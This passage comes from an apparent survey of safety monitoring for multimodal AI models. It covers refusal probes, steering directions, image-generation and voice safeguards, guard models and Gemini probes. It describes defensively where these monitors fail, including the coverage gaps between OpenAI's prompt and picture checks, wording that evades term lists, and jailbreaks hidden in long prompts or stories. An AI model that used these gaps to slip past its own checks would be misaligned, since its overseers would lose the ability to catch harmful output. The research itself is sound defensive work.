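The comparison between adapted and native models depends on whether the four labeled native were built that way, but at least one, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, is an adapter model. According to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), its developers connected an existing image encoder to an existing language model, GLM-4-9B-0414, through a small multilayer network, then trained the combined model on images and text.

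Qwen3.5-9B is harder to classify. Qwen's model card describes it as a language model with a vision encoder and mentions "early fusion training on multimodal tokens". Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement calls the family natively multimodal, but neither document states whether training began from a text-only model. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes Qwen3.5's visual front end as similar to that of Qwen3-VL, which is in the adapted group. The two Qwen3.5 entries may also be the same weights, since other researchers who tested Qwen3.5-9B treated its reasoning mode as a setting they could switch on or off.

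Gemma 4 31B had images in its pretraining data but uses a frozen encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes only the smaller 12-billion-parameter model as trained from scratch. None of the four models is native under the strict definition of Shukor and colleagues, whom Li's team cites for the term.

If GLM is counted as adapted, switching off the text neurons lowers refusal of direct requests by an average of 51 points in the seven adapted models and 25 points in the other three entries. But the drops in the adapted models range from 11 to 87 points, and the three entries probably represent only two models, so the averages are not evidence of a real difference between the groups.

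The study shows that refusal relies on text neurons in models with a separate encoder, including at least one that had images in pretraining. It doesn't show what happens in models like Chameleon. It also doesn't cover cross-attention, because image and text tokens share one sequence in all ten models. Two large open models named in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, could be used to test refusal without an encoder.

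### A blank picture moves the refusal threshold

From the direct requests, Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text and not on the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, dispute this. They attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, and tested 17 open models in 22 settings, counting reasoning on and off separately. If a model refuses a share *H* of the harmful requests and *F* of the harmless ones, its refusal threshold is

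*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily.

The white picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. The refusal rate on the harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3% for the "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5, one of two released with the VLGuard dataset.

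The choice of requests explains much of the disagreement. Li's team kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. These are so far above the threshold for refusal that a change in the threshold hardly affects them. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of them without a picture and 98.5% with a blank one, but its refusals of the risky-sounding harmless requests rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. The teams agree more than it first appears, because Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary photograph has nearly the same effect as a blank picture. For a written request, the presence of a picture matters much more than its content.

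They also measured the average change that a blank picture makes to Qwen3-VL-8B's activation at the last input token. Adding this change to the activation for requests without a picture raised refusals of harmless requests from 44 to 65 out of 100. Subtracting it for requests with a picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

A displacement unrelated to harm can therefore push a model towards refusing. It shifts a refusal probe's scores by a constant amount, as described for LLaVA-1.5, but here it also changes the model's behaviour. The probe could also miss this change, since in two of the five models examined, a refusal signal at the last token did not shift even though the model refused more often.

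### A refusal direction found in text

If pictures shift activations along the refusal direction, a tool that uses this direction has to correct for the shift. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, ran into the problem while trying to make models refuse harmful pictures without any harmful pictures to train on. They took the average activation at the last input token for harmful text requests that the model refused, subtracted the average for harmless ones that it answered, and scaled the result to length 1. With this direction *d*, they changed the activation *h* to

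*h*′ = *h* + *α* (*h* · *d*) *d*,

where *α* sets the strength. An activation that already points towards refusal moves further that way, and one that points away moves further away.

Three models were asked to caption harmful and harmless pictures. At most layers, the change made the models refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, so a direction found using only text partly distinguishes the two. But the change also made the models refuse harmless pictures, including 96.4% of them at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B. The activations for all pictures already pointed towards refusal, and the formula amplified that tendency.

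Their remedy, called MARS, first estimates what all pictures have in common. D'Incà and colleagues ran randomly coloured pictures through the model and took their average activation *m*. For a new input, they calculate

*s* = (*h* − *m*) · *d*

and leave the activation alone if *s* is zero or negative. If *s* is positive, they move *h* along *d* by the distance from *h* − *m* to the nearer of the two text averages, which they centre in the same way. They choose the layer using text data and the coloured pictures, so the method never needs a harmful picture. The table gives the share of captioning requests that each model refused.

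| Model | Harmless, before | Harmless, with MARS | Harmful, before | Harmful, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 68.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 14.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% | 0.6% | 22.9% | 51.1% |

Subtracting *m* is essential, because without it Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. The method also worked on video for most models. It raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of harmful clips from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5 refused only 11.9%.

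The correction leaves some false alarms (10.3% for InternVL3.5). It also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, but a user would notice losing a quarter of the correct answers. The other four models lost no accuracy on MMMU.

### How the two findings fit together

The results of the two studies are compatible, although the neuron study emphasises how text and images differ and the steering study emphasises what they share. Switching off text neurons lowers refusal of harmful pictures, and pushing along a text direction raises it, so pictures reach the refusal mechanism that text uses. A direction also adds up small contributions from thousands of neurons, so it can distinguish harmful pictures even if no single neuron has a measurable effect.

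The overlap is only partial, though. On average, about 70% of the picture-only refusals survived when Li's team switched off the text neurons, compared with about half of the refusals of direct requests. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) found another sign of separation by testing a defence that corrects text and image activations separately. Removing the image correction raised the success rate of one pixel-manipulation attack on Qwen2.5-VL from 4.6% to 46.1%. Removing the text correction mainly weakened the defence against text-based attacks.

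### What a probe on the refusal pathway would catch

Suppose an overseer builds a probe on the text neurons or on the direction *d*, and it perfectly predicts whether the model will refuse. In the picture-only condition, the probe would flag only the harmful requests that the model refuses, which is 62% of them for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 10% for GLM-4.1V. It would miss all the requests that the model helps with, which are the ones an overseer most needs to find.

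A probe that reports a graded score could do better. Qwen3-VL refused only 14% of the harmful pictures by itself but 78% with MARS, so for many pictures that the model would have captioned, the activation was already on the refusal side once the researchers subtracted *m*. An overseer could raise an alarm when *s* is positive and leave the model's answer unchanged. MARS's refusal rates are only a rough guide to how well this alarm would work, because D'Incà and colleagues did not measure *s* as a detector. The overseer would also need to set the threshold using harmless pictures, not text.

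Even a good refusal probe does not directly detect harmful content. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open text model from OpenAI, and found a cosine of 0.16 between them. If an activation moves one unit along the harmfulness direction, a probe along the refusal direction registers only 0.16 of a unit. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found a similar separation for pictures. Models that declined to answer still depended on what the picture showed, and suppressing the refusal signal often restored an answer based on the picture.

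When a user sends the photograph of two cleaning products and asks "What happens if I mix these?", the best reply is a warning about toxic gas. A well-behaved model has no reason to refuse, so a refusal probe should not activate. To detect that the conversation involves hazardous chemicals, an overseer needs a probe for the content rather than for refusal.

The training data in both studies can't separate the signal for harm from the signal for refusal, because the model refused every harmful example and answered every harmless one. Separating them would require adding harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Labelling text by its content, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* did, helps, but the resulting probe may still react to wording. Tsatsos found that text probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

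Neither team fitted a content probe on text and applied it to pictures. The second benchmark from Li's team would suit that experiment because it contains each of the 472 harmful requests as text, as printed words in a picture and as a harmful scene. Measuring false alarms would also require matching harmless scenes, paired with the neutral request.

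## ChatGPT-5 and Janus-Pro: models that draw what they cannot describe

Some models generate pictures as well as text, so they can produce harmful output that a text classifier cannot read. Two text-based measures are still easy to apply. An overseer can test the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject by asking it to answer questions in words, and a developer can filter written requests before the model draws anything. The first measure assumes that a model can describe whatever it can draw. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) encourages that assumption by saying that the feature lets GPT-4o link its knowledge between text and images. In later experiments, this link was unreliable.

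### Nine film posters

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-5 on nine famous film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. For each poster, they asked the model in one conversation for a picture of it on a wall. In another, they asked for an accurate written description without showing the model a picture. Posters suit this test because websites often show them but seldom describe them in detail.

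Claude Opus 4.1 compared each output with the real poster and drew up one list of requirements for both the picture and the description. The researchers repeated the grading three times and corrected it by hand. On average, the pictures failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions about 45%. The description of the second Harry Potter poster put a wand in Harry's hand instead of a sword. It also added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, which are not on the real poster or in the generated picture.

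The lists slightly favour the pictures because some items name things that should not appear. The researchers took these items from inventions the grader had already found, and only the descriptions contained major inventions. In the one grading run with published counts, the descriptions failed 63 of 143 items and the pictures failed 6. Without the 21 items of this kind, the descriptions failed 43 of 122 (35%) and the pictures still failed 6 (5%), so the descriptions' failure rate was still about seven times that of the pictures.

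This evidence is limited to nine posters and one model. Aerni and colleagues could not include Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or Grok, because neither reproduced the posters well enough. When ChatGPT-5 produced several pictures, they kept the most accurate one, though the differences were usually small. It is unclear whether the same network wrote the descriptions and drew the pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that image generation is natively embedded in ChatGPT, but also describes a chat model that calls an image generation tool. If ChatGPT-5 passes the request to a partly separate model, the gap between its pictures and its descriptions is less surprising.

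### Six hundred invented faces

To remove this uncertainty, Aerni and colleagues used two open models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion). Each has a language model as its backbone, with image encoders and decoders attached. The researchers trained only the backbone.

The researchers made 600 portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options, and gave each a random name. They trained the models to draw the right portrait from the name alone, then asked multiple-choice questions such as which eye colour the named person has. Guessing would get about 20% right. The models' answers were barely better than guessing, while their portraits were about three times as accurate as their answers.

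The test favored text because it listed the possible answers and excluded responses that nobody could interpret. Harmon is weak at text in general, so the researchers also replaced the name with a written description of the portrait, with the attributes in German. Harmon then did clearly better than guessing, so poor language skills can't fully explain the result.

A second experiment used invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. The models trained on 80% of the 840 possible combinations and drew the unseen ones accurately too, so they had learned what each word meant rather than just memorising whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position about 97% of the time. When asked in text what the position words meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

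Because the encoders and decoders were frozen, everything the models learned about the names is in the backbone's weights, and the same backbone generates the answers to the questions. The training objective helps explain why those answers are wrong. Janus-Pro, like Emu3, generates a picture as a sequence of codes, and the portraits train the backbone to predict the codes of a blue-eyed face after the name. This training does not directly raise P("blue" | name, question about eye colour), which requires a link from the name to a word. Aerni and colleagues compare this with the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". A text question tests only the link from the name to words, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model hasn't learned what the person looks like.

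### Facts that appear only in pictures

A year later, *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in three other models. The researchers invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey, and trained the models on about 25 pictures of each. The captions named the player but never gave the number. The researchers then asked the models for the number in text, and separately checked whether they drew it correctly.

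They also tried to close the gap by adding examples, for half of the people and objects, in which the model draws the subject, looks at its drawing and states the answer. They tested the other half, first by asking for a direct text answer and then by letting the model draw before it answered.

| Model | Correct in pictures | Correct in text | Text, after added training | Drawing first, after added training |
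|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31% | 9% | 17% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% | 29% | 35% |

Guessing would score about 16%. Before the added training, SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of jersey numbers correctly but stated none correctly. The added training helped all three models on average, and drawing first helped further. An overseer who wants to know what an image generator has learned should therefore have it draw, then examine the drawing. A failed drawing doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because it may have learned the fact but failed to draw it.

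Janus-Pro and Harmon were built on pretrained language models, so they are weak evidence about models trained on text and images from scratch. Their backbones had learned to answer questions in words long before they were trained on the new pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* comes closer to that case because the team trained its own models, although some runs began with a text-only phase. In one experiment with simple rendered scenes, the team removed a concept such as "yellow" from all captions and questions used to teach understanding, but kept it in the image generation data. The models then could not answer questions about colours, shapes, sizes or spatial relations that appeared only in the generation data, though counting transferred slightly.

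When the team later added the missing colours and shapes to the understanding data, however, models that had already learned to draw them learned to answer questions about them faster than models that had never encountered them. Learning to draw had apparently given the models knowledge that a little training could connect to words. A developer who finds that a model can't describe something dangerous should therefore not assume that it still won't be able to after fine-tuning.

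Edits that change a model's text answers also transfer poorly to its pictures. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed selected weights in three models to alter facts, for instance to make a model say that apples are blue. They asked for pictures without mentioning the altered fact. With the most successful combination of model and editing method, the model gave the new answer in text 76% of the time, but only 19% of the pictures showed it. The text test was easier because it checked only the first token of the answer. Having the model write out the relevant fact before drawing raised the share of correct pictures by up to 18.6 points. A developer who uses such edits to remove dangerous knowledge would need to check the model's pictures as well as its text answers.

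### Reading the activations instead of asking

A tool that reads activations might succeed where a text question fails. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between paired sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They then added this direction to the activations at image tokens while the model was drawing. In the middle layers of UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model, directions found in text had 84% as large an effect on pictures as directions found in images.

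The results were similar for Emu3.5, the successor to Emu3, whose text and image activations are nearly at right angles. Text directions changed its pictures slightly more than image directions did, probably because the image directions were weak. So a change such as "happier" can point the same way in text and image activations even when the two occupy separate regions. A probe fitted to text can rank pictures correctly only if these directions match.

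This is encouraging for monitors that read a model while it draws, but the evidence is indirect. Zeng and colleagues used the directions to change pictures and did not test them as detectors. The models had already learned all eight concepts, such as age and cleanness, from both text and images. The method still failed in most settings for one of them, left versus right. Nobody has yet tried it on a fact that a model learned only from pictures, the kind that text questions fail to reveal.

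### Refusal in text and the ability to draw

Aerni and colleagues also ran a safety case study on Janus-Pro. They trained the model to refuse written requests for pictures of a harmless subject, which stood in for a forbidden one. The model then refused most requests with ordinary wording, but far fewer with wording the training had not covered. The training had changed how the model responded to certain words, but when the researchers tested drawing separately from refusal, the model could still draw the subject.

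This result is weaker evidence for modal aphasia than the face experiment. Refusal training can also leave knowledge intact in text-only models, so a gap between text and images isn't needed to explain it. The researchers had taught the model the unusual wording themselves, and refusal rates varied considerably among the three training runs. The study still shows why developers can't rely on a list of forbidden terms, since nobody knows every expression a model has learned to associate with a picture.

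### Which of OpenAI's checks look at the picture

Checking the finished picture avoids much of this problem, because the check doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. OpenAI has checked finished pictures, alongside its checks on requests, since it launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a newer version of these checks.

| Stage | GPT-4o image generation | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Examines the finished picture? |
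|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the image generator | The chat model can refuse | Language models check the request against policy | No |
| Before drawing | Text and image classifiers check the prompt | A multimodal monitor checks the text and any uploaded pictures | No |
| After drawing | Classifiers for child abuse imagery and a multimodal monitor | A multimodal monitor | Yes |

The only pictures the middle stage can examine are those the user supplies, so if a request is entirely text, only the last stage has a picture to examine.

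According to the GPT-4o addendum, adding refusals by the chat model to the other two stages cut the share of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% on prompts from outside testers trying to defeat the safeguards. It also raised the share of acceptable requests that the system wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, adding these refusals barely changed either figure.

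### Coverage for generated pictures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for the prompt check and the picture check, which companies seldom publish. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and had a grading model use the consensus of ten judgements to identify the pictures that broke its rules. It then measured the share of those pictures that each check would have caught. It repeated the test in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws.

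| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

With only the prompt check, 156 of the 685 forbidden pictures in standard mode would have got through, compared with 27 with both checks. In thinking mode, 242 of 464 would have got through, compared with 58. A picture that one check misses is only slightly more likely than average to get past the other. If their misses were independent, both checks would miss about 20 pictures in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. So the prompt check is worth keeping even though the picture check catches more.

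About 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes, despite the lower coverage in thinking mode. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn dangerous requests into safe pictures, and 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. Coverage may be lower because the requests that still produced forbidden pictures were the ones whose wording looked most innocent, or because the system added harmful details while reasoning, after the prompt check had run. OpenAI does not report which explanation is right.

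These figures probably overstate how well the checks work, because a harmful picture that both the grading model and the monitor classified as harmless would not count as a miss. The card also gives no false-alarm rate for either check in this test. The test did not cover the failure that modal aphasia makes likely, in which a request uses a name that the image generator, but not the prompt check, has learned to link to a particular appearance.

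The Images 2.5 card no longer reports results for each check separately. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst showed a forbidden picture for 1.09% of adversarial prompts and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. For sexual content, Sunburst's checks blocked 89.1% of prompts and let 0.52% produce a forbidden picture, so they stopped over 99% of the prompts that were not already harmless. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let through 2.86%, so they stopped 78% by the same measure. Perhaps nudity is easier to recognise in a picture than instructions for a crime, whose danger depends on what the picture explains.

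OpenAI assessed its image models' knowledge of biology and hacking by adapting tests written for language models. It told the image models to draw their reasoning and final answer, then graded the answer in the picture. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability, but the company applied its stricter biological safeguards anyway. Because the tests grade a final answer to questions first written for language models, they could miss knowledge that a model can express only as a diagram.

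## GPT-4o voice and multimodal guard models: classifying speech and images

OpenAI checks a generated picture by giving the picture itself to a multimodal monitor. It could instead have another model describe the picture, then run a text classifier on the description. The same two options exist for checking users' photographs and speech. Converting to text avoids the modality gap, because the classifier receives the kind of input its developers set its threshold for. But the classifier can't detect anything that the conversion leaves out. Conversion should work better for speech than for pictures, because careful people will usually agree more about which words were spoken than about what to describe in a photograph.

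### From three models to one

ChatGPT's first voice mode was a pipeline in which one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model answered the transcript, and another model read the answer aloud. According to *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (吕, 2026), this was slow and lost the user's tone, emotion and background noise, and the assistant could not laugh or sing.

The pipeline had one advantage for oversight, in that the language model received only the transcript, so a text classifier could check everything that might affect the answer. Transcription errors did little harm to this check, because the classifier and the language model received the same wrong words. The strict driving pipeline has the same advantage, because its planner receives only the object list.

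OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a different design, in which a single network is trained end to end on text, images and sound. GPT-4o takes in speech and produces speech directly, in 320 milliseconds on average, which is close to human response time in conversation. Because GPT-4o doesn't need a transcript, OpenAI makes one just for its text classifier, which doesn't receive the audio. If the transcription software mistranscribes a mumbled request that GPT-4o interprets correctly, the classifier will assess something the user didn't say.

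### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a user says, "I mixed them like you said. Is it supposed to smell like this?" The speaker is a hoarse, frightened child, and someone nearby is coughing.

| In the recording | In a plain transcript? | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The words | Yes | They may point to a chemical hazard, depending on the earlier conversation |
| A child's voice | No | The child needs simple instructions and an adult's help |
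| Hoarseness and fear | No | The gas may already be affecting the speaker |
| Another person coughing | No | Someone else may be in danger |

A text classifier could easily mistake this for a question about cooking. Some transcription software adds labels such as "coughing" or "second speaker", but only for sounds its developers thought to include.

The assistant's side of the conversation has the same problem. If GPT-4o gave the right advice but in the child's own voice, a transcript would not show the imitation. In testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

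### OpenAI's checks on words and on sound

OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's, and blocked the output if the classifier flagged some severe categories of content. It also blocked the output if the user's transcript contained erotic or violent language.

Two of the checks examined the sound of the output. One classifier compared the model's voice with the approved preset voice while the model was speaking, and cut the model off if they differed. Other filters blocked music. OpenAI lists no classifier that examined the raw sound of the user's speech. For risks that depend on the user's voice, it relied on training GPT-4o itself. After that training, GPT-4o correctly refused 98% of requests to identify a speaker by voice, up from 83%.

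The voice classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, with a precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common the wrong voice is, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of its test clips had it. If half did, 96% precision would mean false alarms on about 4% of the clips with the right voice. At that rate, if the wrong voice occurred in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, about 98% of the alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may end more non-English conversations than necessary.

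To compare speech with text, OpenAI converted its existing safety tests to audio with a speech synthesiser. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time for text and 93% for speech, and avoided unnecessary refusals 81% of the time for text and 82% for speech. So OpenAI's text refusal training carried over well to speech. But OpenAI scored transcripts of the answers, so the test could not detect harm in how the model said something. The synthetic speech also lacked most of what makes real recordings difficult. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable.

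### Voice models that listen while they speak

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a new voice model, GPT-Live, in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the model acknowledges users while they are still speaking and slows down on request. Developers have had access since September, when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced a version that listens and speaks at the same time and can pass harder reasoning to other models. At the July launch, GPT-Live passed this reasoning to GPT-5.5, according to 吕.

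A live voice conversation has no clear point at which the user has finished and a classifier can assess the whole request. Either the classifier judges unfinished sentences, or the system delays its answer to wait for more speech.

If GPT-Live passes its questions to a second model as text, an ordinary classifier could read them, as it could read the written instructions in Gemini Robotics 1.5. The classifier would not receive anything the voice model handled by itself, which probably includes most casual conversation.

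吕 reports that Google's Gemini Live uses one set of weights for sound, video, images and text, while ByteDance's Doubao uses a model built specifically for speech.

### The same requests, typed and spoken

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared speech with text in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The researchers gave each model 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories, both as text and as synthetic speech. Every recording used the same neutral American voice, so differences between speakers could not affect the comparison.

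Another language model then discarded answers that showed the tested model had misunderstood the request, and sorted the rest into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, and harmful answers. The table gives the results for speech.

| | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless answer | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Risky or harmful answer | 9.9% | 11.4% |
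| Cross-modal safety inconsistency | About 22% | About 31% |

Aloufi and colleagues describe the last measure as the relative loss of safety from text to speech, but they give no formula. Qwen2-Audio's score of 31% could be a relative fall in refusals, from about 67% of typed requests to 46% of spoken ones, which would be a serious gap. It could also be a relative rise in risky or harmful answers, from about 8.7% with text to 11.4% with speech. On that reading GPT-4o would score about 40%, because its unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%. The measure can't be the relative fall in safe answers, because about 88% of Qwen2-Audio's answers to speech were safe, and a 31% fall would put the figure for text at 128%.

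The measure might also count requests that got a different label in speech than in text. If so, an unreliable judge could produce much of the inconsistency by itself. This judge agreed with a human on only 68% of safety labels in a sample of 50 answers, though some of those disagreements may have been between neighbouring categories.

The study's accent results are more useful for judging transcripts. In a separate test, the researchers varied the speaker's accent and emotion while keeping the words the same, and the severity of the answers to harmful requests varied with both. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the gap was widest between African accents and English or American ones, and for Qwen2-Audio between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. A perfect transcript of a request would be the same for every speaker, so a text classifier would give every recording of that request the same score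 even though the model treats them differently.

Aloufi and colleagues also conclude that a model's architecture drives its safety behaviour. Their experiment can't establish this, because both models they tested feed continuous speech features into a language model. They didn't test a transcription pipeline or a model trained to process speech as tokens of its own.

### Guard models for images, video and sound

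A multimodal guard model takes in the image or recording directly. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard 3 Vision, in 2024. It has 11 billion parameters and is based on Llama 3.2 Vision, so it takes in images through cross-attention. Meta released Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, in 2025.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compares both with a newer guard from NVIDIA. Nemotron 3.5 has only 4 billion parameters. It separately labels the user's message, which can include one image, and the assistant's response, if there is one, as safe or unsafe. An operator can also give it a written policy to apply. The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts.

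| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, images with text | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| MM-SafetyBench, images with text | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| WildGuard, text only | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| XSTest, text only | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Meta's second guard was much better on images than its first but no better on these text sets. NVIDIA built Nemotron on Gemma 3 4B, a small general model from Google. Before NVIDIA fine-tuned it, Gemma scored 0.75 on VLGuard and 0.60 on MM-SafetyBench, matching Llama Guard 4 on one test and beating it on the other.

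Singh and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless exam questions, scanned documents and diagrams. Nemotron flagged 3.0% of them and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.6%, so Nemotron's better detection came with few extra false alarms on such material. Most of Nemotron's false alarms were on scanned documents, perhaps because they resemble private records. These sets don't include harmless pictures that look dangerous, such as two bottles of cleaning product with a question about where to store them.

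Nemotron can't take in sound or video. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that takes in both, as well as text and images, and comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It writes a short explanation before its verdict. The researchers first trained it on explanations from larger models, then used reinforcement learning on cases it got right only some of the time. The reward was half a point for judging the user's prompt correctly and half for judging the response correctly. They deducted points for length only when both verdicts were right, so the guard could still reason at length about difficult cases. The length penalty cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 without reducing accuracy.

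The next table gives their average F1 scores for harmful prompts, in percent.

| Model | Text | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 62.8 | 38.8 | 52.7 | Not supported |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30B (a general model) | 76.9 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 83.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7B | 82.0 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 |

GuardReasoner-Omni's lead on images is probably smaller in practice than in these tests. Its training data came partly from the same collections as the tests, including VLGuard and two other image sets, so it had learned from similar images and the same definitions of harm. Differences in definition may also explain some of Llama Guard 4's low scores. For example, it scored 8% on surveillance footage of crimes, but a guard designed to catch users' harmful requests would not necessarily flag a video of a burglary.

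The average for sound also combines very different results. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 100% on a spoken version of AdvBench. The original AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and a guard that flags everything would also score 100% on such a set. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 45% on MuTox, a collection of toxic and ordinary speech in many languages. It scored 80% on NVIDIA's spoken safety set, which was not in its training data, slightly below the general model's 82%.

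Zhu and colleagues argue that a guard should process sound directly because transcription discards hostile tone, urgency and background noise. That is a good reason to build such a guard, but their results don't show that GuardReasoner-Omni uses any of this information. It could do well on spoken requests just by recognising the words. The obvious test is to give transcripts of the same recordings to a good text guard, but the published comparison doesn't include this. It is also unclear whether OMNIGUARD's speech classifier uses anything beyond the words, because it was trained on text prompts read aloud.

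### Why a guard's misses differ from the model's

A guard model has its own encoder, training data and limit on detail, so it may recognise different things in a picture than the model it protects. Suppose the photograph of two bottles goes to Chameleon, with Nemotron as the guard. If Chameleon's tokenizer loses the small print on the labels but Nemotron can still read it, the guard would flag a danger that Chameleon could not have recognised. If the protected model can make out finer detail than the guard, it might read the ingredients and explain how to combine them while the guard recognises only two bottles.

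A guard can be more useful if its errors differ from those of the model it guards. Suppose a model helps with 20% of harmful pictures and its guard misses 20%. If the two kinds of error are independent, only 4% of the harmful pictures get both a helpful answer and no alarm. If the guard misses exactly the pictures that the model helps with, the figure is 20% and the guard adds nothing. Nemotron is a fine-tuned Gemma 3, so it should share more errors with Gemma 3 than with Chameleon. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

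A guard also can't tell an overseer what the protected model has recognised. For that, one has to read the model's activations.

### Probes on Gemini and Beam

Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. They fitted probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on nine sets of text-only prompts. The test prompts differed from the training prompts in length, in the source of the ordinary traffic, and in the attackers' methods.

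Length caused the most dramatic failure. Their simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ.

If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score 0, the average score is about 0.001. The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so the surrounding harmless code can't lower the score. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

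| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

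The selected probe had no long prompts in its training data. Training on them directly also worked but cost 22 times as much.

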